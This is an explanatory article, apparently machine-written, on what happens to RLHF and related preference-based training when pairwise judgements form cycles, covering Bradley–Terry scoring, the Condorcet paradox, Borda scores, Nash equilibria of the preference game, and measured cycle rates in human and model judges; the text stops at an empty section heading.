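# What happens to policy training when the reward signal is intransitive

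## How pairwise judgements train a policy, and what a preference cycle is

A reward signal is intransitive when the judgements behind it form a cycle, as when output B beats output A, C beats B, and A beats C. Such signals can arise wherever a system learns from comparisons between outputs rather than scores on a fixed scale. Language models learn from human comparisons of this kind. Game-playing agents meet the same structure when one strategy defeats a second, the second defeats a third, and the third defeats the first. Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that a number measures how good each action is, and searches for the actions with the largest number. When judgements form a cycle, no set of numbers agrees with all of them, and there may be no best output.

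### Policies, judges and win rates

A policy, written π, is the rule that training adjusts. For a language model, it is a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. For example, the model might give one answer 70% of the time and another 30%. A real model's possible responses are practically unlimited, but three are enough to show most of what can go wrong.

A judge picks the better of two outputs. The judge can be a single person. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early and influential example, replaced the environment's usual reward with a human overseer, who compared two short segments of an agent's behaviour and stated a preference. If the judge is a group, the quantity of interest is the probability that a randomly chosen member prefers one output to the other.

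The judge is increasingly another model. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open language model from NVIDIA, the developers trained a large model to read two responses, reason about their strengths, give each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and rank the pair. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing all pairs would have taken 120 judgements, so they compared each response only with its two neighbours in a ring, which took 16. The judge saw each response twice, in different positions, because position can affect the verdict. A response's basic reward was the average of its scores from the two comparisons. The later *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares all pairs. Both methods reduce the pairwise verdicts to one number per response.

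The preference matrix P records what the judge would decide for every pair. Its entry P(i, j) is the probability that the judge prefers output i to output j, so P(i, j) and P(j, i) add up to 1, and each output ties with itself at one half. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, test training methods on this small matrix:

| Probability that the row beats the column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
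| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

B beats A with probability 0.9, C beats B with probability 0.9, and A beats C with probability 0.8.

The win rate of a policy π over another policy π′ is the probability that an output drawn from π beats one drawn from π′. It equals the sum of π(i) π′(j) P(i, j) over all pairs of outputs (i, j). For example, a policy that outputs A half the time and C half the time has a win rate of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5 against a policy that always outputs B.

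### The training pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described what became the standard pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written, which gave them a sensible starting policy for the four steps that follow.

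The first step is to collect comparisons. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, and the comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people are asked to compare because choosing between two candidate responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one. They give an example from PRISM, a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred the second answer.

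Then the developers fit a score. They nearly always use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output i one number r(i) and derives every preference probability from a difference:

P(i, j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scored response's probability to about 0.73, and a gap of 2.2 raises it to about 0.9. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the gaps matter, since adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. In practice the scorer, or reward model, is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

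In the third step a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the policy's expected score, by making high-scoring outputs more probable. Left alone, this step tends to go wrong, because the score is only an estimate and the policy can drift towards outputs that exploit its errors. So the fourth step, which runs at the same time, charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the fine-tuned starting model. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of π(i) log(π(i) / π_ref(i)) over all outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts probability where π_ref had little. Training then maximises

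(expected score of π) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_ref),

and the exact solution makes π(i) proportional to π_ref(i) exp(β r(i)). The number β sets the strength of one update. Suppose the reference policy gives two outputs equal probability and their scores differ by 1. With β = 1 the better output ends up with 73% of the probability the two share; with β = 5 it has more than 99%.

A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the policy straight from the comparisons without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

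Developers usually repeat these steps. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers can keep collecting comparisons on the current best policy, refit the score and train again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent introduction to the field, also describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process. Collecting new comparisons on outputs from the policy being trained is called on-policy sampling. It matters a good deal for cycles because the outputs judges compare in each round depend on what the policy learned in the previous round.

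### Transitivity, cycles and the Condorcet winner

Output i beats output j when P(i, j) is greater than one half. Preferences are transitive when the outputs can be ranked so that none beats an output ranked above it. A preference cycle is a set of outputs in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. It is also called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied the problem in elections. In the matrix above, C beats B, B beats A and A beats C, so the three outputs form a cycle.

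It takes no confused judges to make one. Suppose a third of a population ranks the outputs C, B, A from best to worst, another third ranks them B, A, C, and the rest rank them A, C, B. Now count heads:

- The first two groups prefer B to A, a majority of 2/3.
- The first and third groups prefer C to B, again 2/3.
- The second and third groups prefer A to C, again 2/3.

This is the Condorcet paradox, in which each person ranks the options consistently but the majority preferences form a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) builds the same cycle from three people who each give every response a numerical score. Each person therefore has the kind of reward function that RLHF tries to learn, but no such function represents the majority preferences of the population.

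*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) observes that standard reward modelling treats conflicting answers as noisy readings of one shared truth. If so, more data would resolve the conflict, but in the Condorcet paradox more data only confirms the three majorities of 2/3.

A Condorcet winner is an output that beats every other output in pairwise comparison. There can be at most one, since two winners would each have to beat the other. The A, B, C matrix has none, but a matrix can contain a cycle and still have a winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four outputs. Three of them form a cycle, with winning probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.54, while the fourth beats those three with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, so it is the best output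 even though the preferences are intransitive. For training, a cycle among the top outputs is therefore very different from a cycle among outputs that all lose to a Condorcet winner.

Policies can also form a cycle when the preferences between outputs do not. Munos and colleagues take the whole numbers from 1 to 9 as outputs and let the larger number always win, so these preferences are transitive. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with a win rate of 5/9. A policy free to choose any number would always give 9. A cycle in win rates among trained models therefore does not by itself prove that the underlying judgements are cyclic.

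### When a score can represent the majorities

For step two of the pipeline to succeed, Liu, Long and colleagues require only that whenever a majority prefers one output to another, the preferred output gets a higher score, by any margin. They prove that, if no pair is tied, scores like this exist if and only if the preferences contain no cycle.

No score r can represent a preference cycle. On the A, B, C matrix, it would need r(B) > r(A), r(C) > r(B) and r(A) > r(C), which together make r(A) greater than itself. The same contradiction occurs for a cycle of any length.

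Conversely, if there is no cycle, we can assign scores that agree with every majority. We start from any output, move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. Since there are finitely many outputs, this walk must either stop or return to an output it has already visited, which would make a cycle. It therefore stops at an output that nothing beats, and without ties this output beats all the others. We give it the highest score and repeat the process with the rest, assigning the next highest score each time.

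Without ties, any cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking for cycles only requires checking groups of three. If the shortest cycle had more than three members, each would beat the next by a majority, and the last would beat the first. A majority would also prefer either the second member or the last to the other. If the last beats the second, dropping the first member leaves a shorter cycle. If the second beats the last, then the first, second and last form a cycle of three. Either way there is a shorter cycle, which is a contradiction.

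The theorem's condition is weak, so the impossibility applies to every reward model that assigns one number to each output. Bradley–Terry has a much stricter condition, because its scores must match the preference probabilities as well as their direction. In the example, B beats A with probability 0.9, which requires a score gap of about 2.2, and C beats B with probability 0.9, which requires another 2.2. C should then beat A about 99 times in 100, but it actually wins 20 times in 100. The fitting procedure still returns a set of scores and reports no error. With enough data and a flexible enough model, these scores rank outputs by their average probability of beating a randomly drawn competitor, which is called the Borda score.

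### The preference game

One can also work with the matrix directly, without a score. In the preference game, two players each choose a policy. The first receives her policy's win rate over her opponent's, minus one half, and the second receives the negative of that amount, so the game is zero-sum. Munos and colleagues proposed training language models toward the game's solution, which is the policy whose lowest win rate against any opponent is as high as possible.

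That policy is a Nash equilibrium, which in this game means that no other policy beats it more than half the time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists when there are finitely many outputs. A policy's exploitability is the best opponent's win rate against it minus one half. In the example, always giving A loses to B with probability 0.9, so its exploitability is 0.4. Always giving B also has an exploitability of 0.4, because it loses to C with probability 0.9, and always giving C has an exploitability of 0.3.

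An equilibrium that puts all its probability on one output is pure, and one that spreads it over several is mixed. A mixed policy gives different whole answers on different occasions rather than blending them into a compromise. Liu, Long and colleagues show that, without ties, a pure equilibrium exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, and that the winner is then the only equilibrium. The A, B, C game has no Condorcet winner, so an opponent can always answer a fixed output with the one that beats it. Its equilibrium is therefore mixed, with probabilities 4/11 for A, 3/11 for B and 4/11 for C.

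Many training methods add a KL penalty with weight τ to the game to make learning more stable. The penalty also changes the game, and the policy at the new equilibrium may lose to some opponent in more than half of comparisons.

### Four outcomes of training

A policy trained on pairwise judgements behaves in one of four ways. It can settle on one output, which is the right result when a Condorcet winner exists, but a policy that fully optimises a single fitted score tends to do this even when there is no such winner. It can cycle, with probability moving from A to B to C and back to A. It can jump between extremes, producing almost only A for a while, then almost only B. Or it can settle on a mixture of outputs, which may or may not be the equilibrium of the original game.

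Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues ran different training methods on the matrix above, all from the same starting policy of 20% A, 50% B and 30% C. Depending on the method, the policy circled, jumped or reached a stable mixture, with repeated DPO producing the jumps. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that even with a single method and the same preference cycle, the policy can either circle or settle, depending on the size of β, the share of on-policy comparisons and how closely the reference policy follows the policy in training.

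## Where preference cycles come from and how common they are

Some preference cycles come from judging errors, such as noise or a biased judge, and others come from real differences in what people want. Better measurement can remove only the cycles that come from errors.

### Four ways to make a cycle

In the Condorcet paradox, disagreement between people with consistent preferences causes the cycle. The three groups need not be equal in size. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) shows that a cycle appears whenever each group makes up less than half of the population. Suppose 40% of people rank the outputs C, B, A from best to worst, 35% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them A, C, B. Then 75% prefer B to A, 60% prefer A to C, and 65% prefer C to B.

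Cycles of this kind can't be arbitrarily strong. Nobody with a consistent ranking can prefer B to A, C to B and A to C all at once, so each person agrees with at most two of the three majorities. Across a population, the three probabilities therefore add up to at most 2, as they do in this example. In the A, B, C matrix from the previous section, they are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, which add up to 2.6, so disagreement among people with consistent rankings could not produce that matrix.

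A single judge can produce a cycle by weighing attributes differently from pair to pair. Suppose a judge compares answers on accuracy and tone. If two answers are within 5 points on accuracy, the judge treats them as equally accurate and picks the one with the better tone. If the gap is larger, the judge picks the more accurate answer.

| Answer | Accuracy | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 |
| B | 85 | 2 |
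| C | 80 | 3 |

B beats A on tone and C beats B on tone, but A beats C because its 10-point lead in accuracy is too large to ignore. The judge applies the same rule every time, so repeating the comparisons reproduces the cycle.

Random error can also produce cycles. If three answers are equally good and the judge picks at random in each pair, there are eight equally likely sets of verdicts, and two of them (25%) are cycles. A judge with a clear ranking who gets each pair wrong 10% of the time will still give cyclic verdicts about 9% of the time. Repeating each comparison and taking the majority soon removes the cycles caused by these errors, but when the three answers are equally good, the majority verdicts are still random and the rate stays at 25%.

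The last cause is systematic bias, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. If a judge with this bias compares three equally good answers, seeing B before A, C before B, and A before C, its verdicts form a cycle. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts turns the cycle into three ties. The ring of 16 responses used for Nemotron 3 Nano has a similar safeguard. If the judge always picked the first answer, its verdicts would form a cycle around the ring, but each response would have one win and one loss, so the bias would largely cancel out of the scores.

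### Experiments on people

The classic demonstration is the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky offered Harvard students choices between pairs of gambles from a set of five. The first gave a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each of the others raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, down to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The students saw the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay out. Most students chose the bigger prize between neighbours but the better chance between the first and last gambles, which completes a cycle like the accuracy-and-tone judge's, with prize size in place of tone.

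Tversky designed the gambles to produce this effect, and picked eight of 18 students because they showed signs of it in a first session. The experiment therefore shows that such cycles are possible, but gives little evidence of how common they are.

Later researchers questioned even that much. Each student chose 20 times between every pair, and a student with no preference will often choose one option 11 times and the other 9 by chance. Chance majorities like this in three pairs can form a cycle. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight students.

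What counts as a violation of transitivity depends on how one models choices that vary. By a common convention, a person prefers one option to another if they choose it at least half the time. *CurmElo*, a paper on forced-choice rankings, attributes this convention to Block and Marschak. Weak stochastic transitivity requires preferences defined this way to be transitive. The random preference model instead supposes that a person draws a fresh, consistent ranking for each choice. Kalenscher and colleagues looked for brain activity linked to intransitive preferences in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*. In a commentary on that paper, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) apply both standards to its data. They object that Kalenscher and colleagues classified participants with a numerical index not based on any model of choice.

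A person's preferences can cycle on average even if every choice follows a consistent ranking. Suppose someone draws one of the three Condorcet rankings at random for each choice, with equal probability. They will choose B over A, C over B and A over C two thirds of the time each. For training, their preference matrix is the same as that of a population split equally among the three rankings.

*Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* also attributes cycles to random error in working out what each option is worth. The researchers reasoned that if people avoided cycles by remembering their earlier choices, cycles would become rarer as the task went on. They found no such trend, either in people with damage to the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, or in the other participants.

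Noise does not seem to explain every violation of transitivity, though. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, a 2022 working paper, the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Michele Garagnani use response times to separate preferences from mistakes. People usually decide faster when they like one option much more than the other, so response times give evidence of how strong a preference is. Applying this method to two existing datasets, they conclude that a sizeable share of the violations reflects truly intransitive preferences, and that no model of noisy scores can account for them.

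All of this evidence comes from laboratory choices. Cycle rates for the human comparisons that train language models are much harder to find, partly because a dataset can reveal a cycle of three only if people compared all three pairs of responses to the same prompt. For *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) gathered 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions, but they measured cycles only in model judges. More than 1.2 million of the human comparisons come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, and the dataset counts one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later and has a higher score. These preferences cannot form a cycle because the preferred comment always has the higher score. Researchers have also built cyclic preference matrices from the human ratings in HelpSteer, but those cycles depend partly on how the ratings are combined.

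Disagreement is easy to find, but it need not produce a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) fits a mixture of rankings to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favours sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favours lawful and high-status people such as doctors and executives, and the remaining 15% follows a third pattern. If 59% of people always followed the same ranking, every majority vote would match that ranking, so the majority preferences would contain no cycle.

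### Model judges

Model judges are easy to query, so we have far more evidence about them. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks language models by how often a judge model prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. For each instruction, they had GPT-4-Turbo or GPT-3.5-Turbo compare every pair of answers from three models. The judge compared each pair twice in each order, and they averaged its stated probabilities.

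Their simpler measure is the percentage of instructions on which the three verdicts contradict transitivity. It counts slight and severe contradictions equally, so they added a second measure based on probabilities. For each pair, they use the Bradley–Terry model to calculate the win probability that the other two pairs imply. They then measure how far this is from the probability the judge gave, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and average the result over the three pairs. For example, if A beats B with probability 0.8 and B beats C with probability 0.8, then A should beat C with probability 0.94. If the judge gives 0.6, it still prefers A to C, so there is no cycle, but the probability is lower than single scores for A, B and C would predict.

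| Models compared | Cyclic, GPT-4-Turbo | Deviation, GPT-4-Turbo | Cyclic, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Deviation, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each clearly better than the next | 3.98% | 0.112 | 21.37% | 0.265 |
| One clearly better, the other two close | 5.96% | 0.134 | 22.48% | 0.259 |
| Two close, the third clearly worse | 3.98% | 0.122 | 22.86% | 0.263 |
| Each close to the next | 8.45% | 0.143 | 20.87% | 0.263 |

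GPT-4-Turbo's cycles become about twice as common when the models being compared are close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate hardly changes and is not far below the 25% that random choices would produce.

Position bias explains much of the difference. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts changed when the two answers were shown in the opposite order. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts changed much less often, and its cycles were concentrated on instructions where the order mattered. A few cycles occurred even when all three verdicts were the same in both orders. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs when answers are similar in quality.

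Averaging over both orders gave GPT-4-Turbo 17% to 44% fewer cycles than showing each pair once in a random order. It gave GPT-3.5-Turbo slightly more, perhaps because averaging left many of its preferences close to 0.5, where a tiny difference decides the winner. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles, and allowing ties increased both.

When results were averaged over all instructions, no three of the 20 models still formed a cycle, as long as the judge saw each pair of responses in both orders. The rankings still depended on the baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of models always kept the same rank. On average, 61% of models kept their rank between any two baselines.

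Measurements published in 2026 put most judges in a similar range. Jahan and colleagues report violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash on long answers. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic on average, but a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle. On fluency, one judge produced cycles for two thirds of the documents.

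Those figures are consistent because eight summaries make 56 triples, so even a low rate per triple can produce a cycle on many prompts. Sixteen responses make 560 triples, so a 1% rate would mean an average of between five and six cyclic triples per prompt. The cycles were also unevenly spread. For one document, 30.4% of Mistral-Small-3.1's triples were cyclic, which is more than expected by chance.

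In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) looked at what remains after removing position bias. Four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, compared summaries of 200 news articles. The researchers kept the summaries similar in length. When ties were not allowed, swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article from the end of the prompt to the beginning could turn a preference for the last summary into a preference for the first.

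Zarei and colleagues then kept only the triples in which all three verdicts were the same in both orders. At most 1.7% of these were cyclic, and half of the test settings had no cycles. This suggests that position bias causes most of the cycles. However, in the worst settings the filter left only 117 to 161 of 800 triples, and finding no cycles in 117 triples is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%. Discarding that many comparisons is also usually impractical in a training pipeline.

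*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 67.96% non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max, but it is not comparable with the rates per triple. It measures the share of responses that belong to some cyclic group. A verdict that changes when the two responses are shown in the opposite order counts as a tie, and a tie links the responses in both directions. If A beats B and both tie with C, all three responses therefore count as non-transitive, although they form no cycle in the sense used here.

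Judges also have inconsistencies that neither noise nor position explains. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open models to compare every pair from a set of 50 items, in both orders and with four different wordings. They tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.7, then A beats C with probability at least 0.7. If A beat C with probability 0.6, the judge would fail the test without having cyclic preferences, so a failure is weaker evidence of intransitivity than a cycle is. A judge that gave each item a fixed score, added independent noise from the same distribution to each, and picked the higher total would always pass. Nearly all combinations of model and task failed, even with the wording and order held fixed.

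Some of the failures were full cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. On factual questions, the mixture seems to capture confusion rather than a conflict of values. In the mixture for DeepSeek-R1 14B's comparisons of the populations of 50 American cities, two components with a combined weight of 41% ranked Denver third, while the largest component ranked it 41st.

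None of these judges is among the leading models of late 2026. Current judges may produce even fewer cycles, since GPT-4-Turbo produced far fewer than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the responses they compare are also getting closer in quality.

### Why more responses mean more cycles

Liu, Long and colleagues prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. In their setting, m labellers each rank the same n responses at random, and the majority decides each pair. If all rankings are equally likely and there are at least three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

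1 − c₁ e^(−c₂ n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

If three labellers independently rank three responses at random, the probability that their majority preferences form a cycle is about 5.6%. A cycle needs at least two votes for each of its three comparisons, or six in total. Each labeller's ranking can agree with at most two of those comparisons, so the labellers must hold the three rankings of the Condorcet paradox, one each. There are six ways to assign these rankings and six more for the cycle in the opposite direction, which gives 12 of the 6³ = 216 possible combinations.

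If we divide the responses into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the probability that none of them contains a cycle is 17/18 raised to the number of groups. With 16 responses there are five groups, and the probability of a cycle is at least about 25%. With 150 responses it is at least 94%.

Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response i has a positive weight λ(i). A labeller ranks the responses by picking a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then picking from the rest in the same way until none remain. If all weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, the same formula holds, but its constants now depend on the bounds and the number of labellers.

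They conclude that a reward model will almost certainly fail to capture human preferences. But this does not follow for the population the labellers come from. Under the Luce model, the probability that a random labeller prefers i to j is

λ(i) / (λ(i) + λ(j)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. If the weights differ, the population's preferences are transitive, and a reward model can represent them without error. The cycles in the theorem come from asking only a few people.

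Suppose three responses have weights 4, 2 and 1. In the population, the first beats the second with probability 2/3, the second beats the third with probability 2/3, and the first beats the third with probability 4/5. Three labellers will produce a cycle about 2.5% of the time, but with 101 labellers the probability falls below 0.1%. The theorem avoids this fall by fixing the number of labellers while the number of responses grows without limit, so more and more responses have nearly equal weights. The theorem is a good reason to be wary of small panels, which are common in practice, but hiring more labellers would remove these cycles.

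Liu and colleagues also calculated how often cycles arise in populations of consistent people. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so such a population can be described by the proportion of people who hold each ranking. They drew these proportions at random, and about 6% of the resulting populations had cyclic majorities. This shows that cycles do not require an unusual balance of opinion. It is not an estimate of how often they occur, because the calculation treats every possible mixture of opinions as equally likely, and there is no reason to expect that of real populations.

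### Cycles among the best outputs

A large set of responses will often contain a cycle somewhere, but for a policy trained to find the best output, it matters more whether the cycle is at the top. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, responses can always be divided into ordered groups, each a single response or a cycle, so that every response in a higher group beats every response in a lower one. If the top group is a single response, that response is the Condorcet winner. Otherwise the top group is a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner. Every Nash equilibrium of the preference game puts all its probability on the top group, so cycles further down do not change the solution.

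A prompt can have a preference cycle and still have a best response. If eight responses contain exactly one cyclic triple, that triple can occupy any of six positions in the ranking, and only the top position leaves the prompt without a best response. The share of documents with a cycle in Gupta and Kumar's experiment is therefore higher than the share with no best response. Xu and colleagues' experiment had only three answers to each instruction, so every strict cycle meant that no answer was best.

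Liu and colleagues prove that, under the Luce model with a fixed number of labellers, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls to zero as the number of responses grows, so cycles eventually include the top responses. This probability falls much more slowly than the probability of having no cycle at all. With three labellers and n responses, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses about halves it. Here too the panel is small, and a larger one could reveal a winner that it misses.

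Training may also make cycles among the top responses more likely. As a policy improves, on-policy sampling produces fewer bad responses and more that are about equally good. GPT-4-Turbo made the most cycles when comparing responses of similar quality, and a small panel is most likely to misidentify the majority preference on these comparisons. A cycle rate measured on a varied set of responses before training may therefore underestimate the rate among the responses the judge has to compare later.

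## What happens when a cycle is compressed into one score

A Bradley–Terry fit produces a set of scores even when the preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can match. The fitting loss is convex, so if every pair is compared and every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting scores are unique up to an added constant. A round of training on these frozen scores therefore gives the policy a fixed target rather than a cycle to follow. The cycle instead affects which output gets the highest score, and this depends on which comparisons the developers collected.

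### Why the fitted score follows the Borda score

Suppose developers draw both outputs in each comparison independently from a sampling distribution μ. With unlimited data, fitting the Bradley–Terry model means choosing the scores r that minimise

L(r) = − Σ μ(i) μ(j) P(i, j) log σ(r(i) − r(j)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of outputs. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score r(i) is zero, which gives

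Σ_j μ(j) σ(r(i) − r(j)) = Σ_j μ(j) P(i, j).

The right-hand side is the Borda score of output i, its average probability of beating an opponent drawn from μ. The left-hand side is the fitted model's prediction of that average. The function f(t) = Σ_j μ(j) σ(t − r(j)) is the same for every output and always increases with t, and f(r(i)) equals the Borda score of i by the equation. An output with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score, which proves the theorem.

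Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating tournament players, and credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with restating the theorem for RLHF in 2024.

As in the standard pipeline, training then makes π(i) proportional to π_ref(i) exp(β r(i)), so the probabilities of the outputs with the highest Borda scores grow most relative to the reference policy. Without a KL penalty, the policy always gives the output with the highest Borda score. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls this the maximal Borda rule.

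In the proof, each output's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, which can break basic guarantees. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies scores that are a linear function of fixed features, as when developers train only the last layer of a reward model. Such a model can rank one response above another even if every annotator prefers the other, which the Borda rule never does.

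### The sampling distribution picks the winner

In the A, B, C matrix, B beats A and C beats B 90% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. If developers sample the three outputs equally often, the Borda scores are 0.467 for A, 0.500 for B and 0.533 for C. The fitted scores are about −0.13, 0 and 0.13. They predict that C beats A 57% of the time, but C wins 20% of the time.

With a uniform reference policy and β = 5, training on these scores gives a policy that outputs A about 15% of the time, B 29% and C 56%. With β = 50, it outputs C more than 99% of the time. A beats this second policy almost 80% of the time, even though the policy appears to have converged on a best answer.

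C's win also depends on equal sampling:

| Share of A, B and C in the comparisons | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.467 | 0.500 | 0.533 | C |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.30 | B |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.79 | C |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.51 | A |
| 4/11, 3/11, 4/11 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |

When one output appears in most of the comparisons, the output that beats it gets the highest score. Preferences are the same in every row, so the sampling distribution alone determines where the cycle breaks. The last row uses the game's mixed equilibrium as the sampling distribution, so all three outputs tie and training leaves the reference policy unchanged. If developers refit the score on outputs from the newly trained policy, the sampling distribution changes and so does the training target,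 as a later section discusses.

If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, the choice of pairs to sample would not change the fitted scores, because the true scores would fit every pair exactly.

Near-duplicates can accidentally shift the sampling distribution. Language models often produce several paraphrases of one answer, and Halpern and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry fit treats each as a separate competitor. If we add one paraphrase of A to the three outputs and sample all four equally, half the comparisons are against some version of A, and B wins with a Borda score of 0.60. If we add a paraphrase of C instead, A wins with 0.55. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed a correction that gives responses in crowded regions less weight, so that an answer and its paraphrase together count as roughly one answer. Someone still has to choose how to measure similarity, and that choice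 affects the winner.

Sampling can also keep a Condorcet winner from ranking first. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two of five people rank three colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by three votes to two. But red gets seven votes in total and blue only six, so red gets the highest fitted score if every pair is sampled equally. If most comparisons involve blue, blue comes first, since both of the other colours usually lose to it. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that RLHF can miss a Condorcet winner.

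Chen and colleagues study how much the sampling distribution can change the ranking under identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and, in effect, uses the Borda score as r. Assuming a uniform reference policy, no sampling distribution fixed in advance always gives the Condorcet winner the highest probability. For any preference matrix that has a Condorcet winner, though, some sampling distribution does. They also construct transitive preferences for which changing the sampling distribution can move the best output to any rank except last. It can't come last because its Borda score is above one half, while the average score over all outputs, weighted by μ, is exactly one half.

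The results also show that IPO keeps the order under any sampling distribution if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the test that most model judges failed in the previous section. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property, but cyclic preferences cannot.

### Majority-vote labels

Developers often ask several people to compare each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This replaces every probability above one half with 1 and every one below it with 0. With equal sampling, the Borda score then ranks outputs by how many pairwise contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule.

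In the A, B, C example, each output wins one contest and loses one, so all three get the same score and training leaves the reference policy unchanged. Win probabilities of 0.51 would have given the same result. The tie is arguably more accurate than a narrow win for C, but it doesn't reveal the cycle, because three equally good outputs would also get equal scores. The tie also depends on sampling the outputs equally. If A makes up 80% of the samples, B again gets the highest score.

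Majority labels work better when there is no cycle at the top. A Condorcet winner wins all its contests, so the Copeland rule always puts it first, and in the colour example blue now beats red. However, raising the score of an output that never loses always improves the fit, so the winner's fitted score has no finite best value and keeps growing until training stops or a penalty limits it.

The same thing happens when only one person judges each pair, since every label is again 0 or 1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a similar result from Xiao and colleagues, that RLHF with one evaluator per comparison follows pairwise majorities and finds Condorcet winners. With so few votes, though, the majorities in the data may differ from those in the population.

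### How much a score loses

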